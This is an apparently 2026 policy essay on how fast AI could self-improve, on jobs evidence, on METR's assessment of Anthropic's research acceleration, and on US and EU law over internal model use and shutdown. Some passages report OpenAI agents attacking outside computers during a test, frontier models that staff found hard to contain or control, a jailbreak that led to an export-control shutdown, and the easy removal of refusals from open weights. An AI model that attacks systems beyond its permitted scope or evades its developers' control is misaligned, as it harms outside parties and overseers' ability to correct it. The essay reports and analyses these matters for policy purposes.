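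When the White House shut down two Anthropic models in mid-2026, officials acted on a jailbreak rather than demonstrated harm, ordinary customers lost access, and the executive branch used export controls without a new law. A waiting period passed by Congress would at least avoid the last of these problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor think government powers to restrict a technology usually do more harm than good, and their best example is encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But encryption is a favourable example for their view because it turned out to be far more useful than dangerous. It doesn't show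 what a government should do about a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

They do not oppose all regulation. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes. They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it needs money from Congress and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few unpopular companies. This explanation is fair, but it weakens their proposal, since a government too slow to regulate AI well may also be too slow to protect every hospital.

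### What happened to jobs in 2026

The employment figures mostly fit a gradual change. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a workforce of more than 160 million. Some of those companies may have used AI as an excuse. Narayanan says that every company he and his colleagues examined was under financial pressure. However, a count of layoffs leaves out people whom companies never hired.

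Young people seem to be losing out in this way. Three studies looked for the effect by comparing jobs that AI can do much of with jobs that it can't:

| Country and source | What the researchers compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| United States: Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* | Workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, and their peers | Employment 19% lower in the exposed jobs |
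| France: Banque de France (2026), *Generative AI* | Permanent hiring of young people since late 2022, by exposure to AI | A larger fall in exposed occupations, but no discernible fall in total headcount |
| Canada: Statistics Canada, as reported in Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) | Youth hiring in jobs with high and low exposure | No broad evidence of a substantial effect, since hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |

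The comparison helps because a general slump should hurt both groups. It can still mislead if something else hit the exposed jobs harder, such as high interest rates that stopped software companies from expanding. The Canadian result is a warning that young people can have trouble finding work for reasons unrelated to AI. The American and French results suggest that AI is probably causing some of the difficulty, and that employers are adjusting by hiring fewer beginners, which is easier than dismissing experienced staff. We can't infer much from these results about what would happen if AI could do the experienced workers' jobs as well.

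Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion has fared worse. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and said that this would make AI easier to control. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay had already discounted tests involving charity, because people often give willingly, so the finding does not strictly refute their prediction, but it does make the prediction a poor one to rely on.

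### How quickly software work changed

Software is the best place to look for fast adoption, because programmers can start using a new tool the day it appears and a computer can check much of their work. Narayanan argues that even here, AI speeds up only part of the job. People still have to decide what to build, and afterwards they have to test it, maintain it and understand it well enough to answer for it. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. The limit this puts on the total gain is easy to calculate:

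overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work left unchanged + share sped up ÷ its speed-up)

If AI makes coding ten times faster and coding is a third of the time a job takes, the whole job goes only about 1.4 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only 1.5 times faster.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, did far better than that in 2026. In about three and a half months, it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in the programming language Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), one engineer led most of the work with support from a team. The engineer said the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

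GitHub was therefore 3.4 to 6.9 times as fast as its engineer would have expected, with less human labour. By the formula, this is possible only if AI sped up at least 70% to 85% of the work. A rewrite may well meet that condition, because the old program already shows what the new one should do, and engineers can test the new one against the old. Rewriting is close to an ideal job for AI, so this result is a poor guide to how much AI would speed up the design of new software.

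But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and presumably most of that isn't rewriting. If AI had sped up only the coding, and coding were a third of the work, they could ship at most 1.5 times as much. Perhaps AI now helps with deciding and testing too, which would make Narayanan's estimate out of date. Or perhaps the engineers check each line less carefully, or the AI writes more lines than it needs to, so the number of lines alone can't show whether the estimate still holds.

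Companies also have reasons to exaggerate. In May, Google announced that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither it nor the code. They still accepted the growing evidence that agents can work almost alone for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks. At least one profession has changed its daily methods in a year or two, even if it takes much longer to reorganise itself around them.

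### Developers that use their own systems

A frontier developer can avoid most of the delays that slow everyone else, such as finding customers, satisfying a medical regulator or retraining another company's staff, because it can put a new model to work on its own research as soon as training ends. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforce of each leading developer would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems. Slow adoption elsewhere does not protect against such a company, and it could make matters worse if banks and power grids still had old defences when the company's systems became much stronger.

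Narayanan replies that self-improvement would not by itself produce superintelligence. A company might announce that its AI had built its own successor when the AI had only tried many small changes and kept those that worked. Even a real breakthrough would not remove most obstacles outside the laboratory. A new medicine, for example, would still need clinical trials, which can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow the research.

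Evidence also suggests that AI cannot yet do the whole job of AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and that expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with work inside OpenAI and Google also suggests that AI developers face some of the same practical difficulties as other firms.

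The point about clinical trials is convincing for medicine but much less so for dangers that stay inside computers, such as hacking, which needs no trial or factory. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers during a test, without any hospital or bank having to adopt them first. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected organisations to try AI systems in minor roles before trusting them with important ones, so that a system with poor judgement would fail early and harmlessly, but a developer in a hurry might skip that step with its own systems.

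Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In November they and Bommasani founded a research organisation, STABL, partly to measure how close that is. Their principles also allow closer supervision of developers in the meantime. They support transparency requirements and whistleblower protections whichever view of AI proves right. Their objection to restricting innocent people has little force when the danger comes from a developer's own systems.

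### The case for wide access

People can favour wide access to AI without believing that change will be slow. *AI is not normal technology* argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must not slow down its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. Someone who expected superhuman AI next year might want many people to have it because they feared what a single owner would do with it.

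Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about such concentrations of power than about runaway AI. If many companies, universities and governments have capable models, no single owner can dictate terms to the rest, and outsiders can study the models for faults. Using a variety of models also limits the damage from any one fault. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a world that depended on one AI model would have a similar weakness.

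Open-weight models spread access most widely, but unevenly, because the number of copies a user can run depends on how many chips they have. A university with one rack could run hundreds of copies of Kimi K2.6 on short tasks, while a company with a million chips could run millions. The university could use its copies to check the company's claims or find security flaws in its own software. But it could not match the company's research, so publishing weights does more to prevent a monopoly on knowledge than one on power.

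**Defenders need the same tools as attackers.** Automated programs have been better than people at finding security holes for years, and many are free to download. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these programs have helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders have fuller access to their own systems and can fix what they find. If developers made AI models refuse to look for security holes, defenders such as hospitals would lose that help, while a determined state could still train its own model.

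The obvious objection is that nobody can recall published weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct a fault, cut off a criminal or withdraw the model. Once thousands of people have the file, it can do none of these things, and anyone can cheaply remove the model's refusals. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open releases could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend cautiously allowing such releases for now and being ready to change course, although a government that did so could stop only future releases.

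Narayanan and Kapoor argue that withholding weights gains little time, since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They expect a dangerous ability to spread soon in any case, and think governments should use the interval to prepare for it. This is a good reason not to rely on secrecy, but a few months can be valuable. The makers of Firefox, for example, used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to fix security bugs before attackers could use a similar model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could help defenders in the same way, and call existing early-access programmes important but insufficient.

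Their own theory of adoption raises a harder problem. They admit that attackers can skip the slow process that schools, small hospitals and other organisations go through to adopt technology. If a developer publishes a powerful model tomorrow, a criminal can use it that evening, while a hospital may need a budget, a contract and somebody who understands the results.

According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attacks rose markedly from September 2026 as criminals combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) adds that the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. That supports the case for resilience, but it also means many organisations had not taken available precautions. A government that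 allows open weights will probably have to pay people to find and fix security flaws in schools and hospitals, because access to a free model will not get these institutions to do it themselves.

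## How fast could ability and numbers grow?

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their forecast of gradual change is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Aschenbrenner's decisive lead, the limit that Hendrycks and Khoja would enforce by sabotage, and Amodei's speed limit also rest on the assumption that AI could soon greatly speed up its own development.

The process would begin when a developer trained a model good enough to do AI research and ran many copies of it. The copies would look for better ways to train and run models. Some of their discoveries would make the next model more capable, so each copy would do better research. Others would reduce the computing power that each copy needed. If a discovery halved it, a developer with 1 million copies could run 2 million on the same chips. The developer would then start the next round of research with more copies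 of a better model, without buying any hardware.

Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in models' abilities. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and much of the debate is about how both statements can be true.

### Does each round come faster than the last?

Discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones, so the process could fade instead of speeding up. Forethought, a research nonprofit, describes the balance with a single number:

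r = doublings of software performance ÷ doublings of all the research done so far

Software performance is the amount of useful AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, so it rises when models need less computing power or become more capable. Suppose AI does all the research, so each doubling of performance doubles the research staff. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers share the work, so it takes the same time.

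If r is 2, the next doubling takes only 1.41 times as much work, and the doubled staff finishes it in 71% of the time. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much work and therefore twice as long. In general:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r − 1)

Growth speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The table applies the formula to that range, assuming that the first doubling takes six months and r stays constant.

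| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 49 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times as long | 3.6 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 14 months |

The range is wide because researchers have to estimate r from the history of fields such as computer vision, where records of past effort are poor. The numbers of researchers and chips also grew together, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. Davidson and Houlden thought that once AI had fully automated AI research, there was about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of progress within a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth.

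Whether r is above or below 1 matters less in the short run than it may seem. A government would have 3.6 years to prepare for a 32-fold gain if r were 0.8 and two years if it were 1.2, and neither is long for a legislature. The length of the first doubling matters just as much, because if it took two years instead of six months, every time in the table would be four times as long.

### Would AI researchers run out of experiments?

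Researchers have to test their ideas about AI, and the tests need chips. A million AI researchers with enough chips for a hundred experiments would spend most of their time waiting. Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on labour and computing power, it is:

research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

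The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with pilots and planes. If labour and compute both start at 1 and only labour grows, the effect on output depends on σ. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is 1 ÷ (½ ÷ labour + ½). As labour grows, ½ ÷ labour shrinks towards zero, so output can never exceed 2. When σ is 1, output is the square root of the product of labour and compute, and has no ceiling.

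| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

A fairly small change in the elasticity therefore determines whether a huge AI workforce would only double the pace of research or transform it. Even an elasticity of 1 makes runaway growth harder, because doubling the staff would raise research output only 1.41-fold. So with a fixed stock of chips, r would have to exceed 2 for each doubling to come faster than the last.

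The published estimates do not settle the matter. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used data on four leading developers from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, but a second model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, gave roughly zero. Both results fall outside the range in the table, one above it and one below.

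According to METR researcher Kwa (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, with weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. If compute stayed fixed, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise output about 45-fold. These values are a judgement about how research works, and nobody has observed a workforce growing a thousandfold while its chips stayed the same. Substituting labour for compute might be easy at first and almost impossible later.

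Those who expect rapid growth reply that a better research staff would waste fewer experiments. It could catch mistakes before a long run, learn more from small tests and choose the most promising ideas. Every gain in efficiency would also reduce the resources needed for the next experiment. This argument is strong for ideas that work the same way at small and large scale, but much weaker for ideas that fail only in a full-sized training run, because the problem may be impossible to predict by reasoning alone.

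### How much research has sped up at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

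METR concluded that since October 2025, Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Kaplan compared the same index with pretraining loss.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. METR also suggested that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

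AI probably caused most of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, it raised the pace about 1.7-fold.

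Kwa had reached a similar figure in July by a different method. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, and Kwa assumed they had spent half their time coding before the increase. If coding and other research work can partly replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, each researcher gets √8, or about 2.8, times as much done. With Greenblatt's weights and no change in computing power, research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast.

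Kwa's model also helps explain why Anthropic's engineers ship so much more code than a simple bottleneck would allow. If other work were a strict bottleneck and coding took half the time, engineers would have no use for more than twice as much code, even if they could write it instantly. They must either be using code in place of other work or writing a lot of code they hardly need. Kwa thinks AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. Adjusting for that lowers each researcher's gain to about 2 and the gain for research as a whole to about 1.5. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, but METR's 1.7 falls between the two results.

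Employees' own impressions are less reliable. In a METR (2026) survey, people reported that AI made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and made them three times as fast. Kwa reports that Anthropic's staff estimated in March that AI had multiplied their own output by a median of 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions whether that figure can be taken literally, since it would seem to mean that the company would do as well without AI if each employee did four hours' work in every hour. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

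### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR was free to disclose that information had been removed. METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since a good account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to a rival.

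The cuts matter most for the question of experiments. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, which counts against the lowest elasticities. But Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore lack the evidence to check METR's conclusion.

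Anthropic had also told the public less than it told METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

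The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible in a forecast, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In November, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

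### Who leads the research

For AI research to become self-sustaining, its pace has to keep rising as the models improve, and AI has to take over more of the work. Anthropic's doubled pace may only mean that the company gained a very good tool and settled at a higher speed, as offices did when they bought computers.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tracks this second change by measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports one of its results, that Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

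Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that AI leads when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take, and otherwise only collaborates. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The projection rests on only six months of data, and the work that people still lead is probably the hardest to hand over to AI.

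If Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Most of METR's 1.7-fold gain must therefore have come from AI helping with work that people still led, or from further automation after August.

Anthropic tracks computing power partly because outsiders could verify it more easily than most other inputs. How a developer divides its chips between experiments and AI researchers would also suggest which it is short of, since it should give more chips to whichever is holding it back. OpenAI seems to value running AI researchers highly. Patel reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day each at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. At $7,000 a day for 250 working days, that is $1.75 million a year for each researcher.

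### Longer tasks, weaker judgement

Working from outside the companies, METR also measures what models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's horizon is the estimated length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may take much more or much less than ten hours to complete a task of that length.

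In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, so if the trend held, models would handle tasks of about 270 hours by November 2027, or nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those completion times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour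 horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

Horizons are also hard to measure when models can do nearly every task in the test. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she already thought her software forecasts were much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours, on different tasks, was close to her January prediction.

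A more serious limitation is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where results may take months and people may disagree about whether they were good. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people.

Epoch AI tested models on its own work and found the same weakness. Hong reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

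That last fault could be especially damaging in automated research. A human scientist can throw away a model's bad idea, but a fleet of copies that prefers its own bad ideas might spend months of computing power on them. But progress is quick even here. Hong and colleagues recall that a researcher at Epoch AI tried to automate his own job in February, and AI failed every task. By October, the best models were meeting about two thirds of the requirements on a larger set of tasks.

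### Chips, memory and electricity

The number of AI copies that can run at once depends on both how efficient the software is and how fast companies add chips. If the capacity to run a model of fixed size keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, and better software halves the computing power each copy needs, the number of copies grows 6.8-fold in a year. Capacity for 14 million copies working on long tasks would then grow to 95 million.

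More chips also relieve the shortage of experiments. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. With Greenblatt's weights, that raises research input about 1.6-fold a year, even without help from AI researchers. The production function with an elasticity of 0.5 has a ceiling for any fixed stock of chips, but the ceiling rises as companies build data centres.

Leading developers may gain chips faster than the world makes them. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, discusses how these companies can outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. Patel and his interviewer also expect developers to move chips from serving customers to training as recursive self-improvement gets closer. But a company can do this only once. After it has moved all its chips to training, it has to wait for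 new ones, and it has lost the customer income that would have paid for them.

Electricity is a firmer limit. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. The agency says slow grid connections are holding back growth, as are shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the process that joins processors and memory into a working unit.

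If computing power tripled every year for five years, it would grow 243-fold. AI will take a larger share of electricity, but not nearly enough to power that growth. Unless chips become far more efficient, the growth of computing power will slow well before 2030. A shortage of memory more directly limits how many copies of an AI can run at once, especially on long tasks.

None of these shortages would prevent a burst of progress in 2027, because the chips for it are mostly built or on order. They would matter much more if progress depended on several more years of tripling.

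### Why the forecasts disagree

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main premise is that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI has advanced fastest. An AI system recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Like work in those parts of mathematics, an idea for training a model is easy to score, because researchers can check whether the model improves.

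Patel thinks this kind of ability is even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Proving a long list of obscure conjectures would give mathematicians few of the new concepts they want, but AI developers mostly want better results and would welcome a long list of small improvements that nobody fully understood.

Cindy Wu objected that somebody must first define what counts as better in a way that models cannot cheat. Patel (2026) answered in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures already exist, such as pretraining loss or how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had paid for, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating more of it, which AI researchers could do without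 expertise in other fields.

Patel's answer is strong for pretraining, where loss is a natural score. It is weaker for the general abilities he expects to follow, because developers would need good tests of those too, and models did badly when METR asked them to design such tests. If models do not get better at this, people will have to keep choosing the targets, and research will go only as fast as they can choose good ones.

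In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind disagree about when AI research will be fully automated and how much that would speed up progress. Kokotajlo thinks full automation is slightly more likely than not in 2027 and will probably speed up progress a lot. Erdil's median date is 2040, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that better AI would keep finding much better uses for a fixed stock of chips, enough to produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months.

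In terms of the two formulas, Kokotajlo expects r to be high enough, and experiments replaceable enough, for the process to continue through many doublings. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too weak. METR's assessment slightly favours Kokotajlo's view, because research sped up and METR saw no bottleneck ahead. But a twofold gain is compatible with every row of the elasticity table, including the one where output can never more than double.

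Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. Such a system could still be worse than the best human experts. His forecast depends on whether developers can soon fix the gaps in today's models, such as poor judgement on open-ended work, and does not require a runaway process.

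Erdil and Kokotajlo argued less than Patel expected. Both thought the gap between a chance of about 20% and one above 50% did not matter much for what governments should do now, because governments would need a plan even at the lower probability, and neither thinks one exists.

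## Who can control where and how the systems run?

A government planning for a sudden jump in AI would have to influence decisions that companies now make almost alone. A developer decides whether to train a model, when its own staff and agents start using it, which partners get early access, when to release it to the public, whether to publish the weights, and when to shut down running copies. Governments have the most influence over the public release and the least over what happens inside the company beforehand, which may matter more.

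### The law at each stage

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws written for frontier AI developers. These laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it tests for serious dangers and limits them.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026 (UC Davis, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). It concerns "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the final law dropped the ban and follows California's approach.

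The EU's AI Act is stricter than the White House's voluntary framework because it sets binding duties on safety testing and incident reporting (CGTN, 2026). Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Decision | Who makes it today | American law | EU law |
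|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model | The developer | No need for permission | The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations |
| Use it inside the company | The developer | California requires regular summaries of the risks; New York's law starts in January | Research and testing before release are mostly exempt |
| Give it to selected partners | The developer, sometimes with the White House | A voluntary federal framework | The Act probably applies once European partners have commercial access |
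| Open it to the public | The developer, unless the government intervenes | California requires a published report on each new frontier model; export controls can bar foreign users | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models |
| Publish the weights | The developer | The same state reports, but no ban | Lighter duties, except for the most capable models |
| Shut down running copies | The developer, or whoever else runs the hardware | No general duty to be able to do it | The Commission can order a model off the European market |

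No outside body can veto either of the first two decisions. The control in the last row is also weaker than it looks, because taking a model off the market does not stop the developer from running it privately. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but even that power could not have reached copies of a published model running on other people's computers.

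Congress may change the rules in the American column. It has rejected two attempts to override state AI laws (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override them for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A draft from Senate negotiators would also override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft has become law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory in the midterms, although a federal standard could follow.

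### Why internal use matters most

A model's first users are the people and agents inside the company that trained it. If a developer with OpenAI's 2025 output of 220 million tokens a second gave a tenth of that capacity to an unreleased model, it could run more than 600,000 copies at 35 tokens a second each before any customer had access. Those copies might write the company's security software or design the next model, so a fault in them could spread to either.

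Federal officials see a model only near the end of this period. The voluntary framework gives them up to 30 days with a model before its release. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that companies were told at a White House meeting in August to share models as close to release as possible instead of early versions. This timing makes sense if the aim is to find out what criminals could do with the finished product, but it gives no protection against a model that causes harm during development.

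California is a partial exception. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments, normally every three months. But Anthropic's new internal models appeared about 45 days apart in the autumn of 2026, so a quarterly summary could cover two generations, one already out of date. The state can fine a company that breaks the law, but it can't order the company to stop using a model.

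In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

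OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Staff fears are not a measurement, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, Anthropic conceded the main point. Holding back a release would keep the model away from criminals, but it would leave the model inside the company, where the law is weakest, and give that company sole use of it.

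### Washington's improvised veto

President Trump signed the executive order behind the federal framework on June 2, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the order creates no licensing requirement and that its 30-day window for government access was 90 days in an earlier draft. Agencies would use a secret test of hacking ability to decide which models are covered. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that the threshold is also classified, and that officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

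The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 showed within two weeks that the government had stronger powers. The Commerce Department's June 12 export-control directive barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the models. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not itself order a general shutdown. But it covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company reportedly had no reliable way to check every user's nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone.

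Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic called the jailbreak behind the directive narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. On June 30, the company announced that Commerce had lifted the controls (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026).

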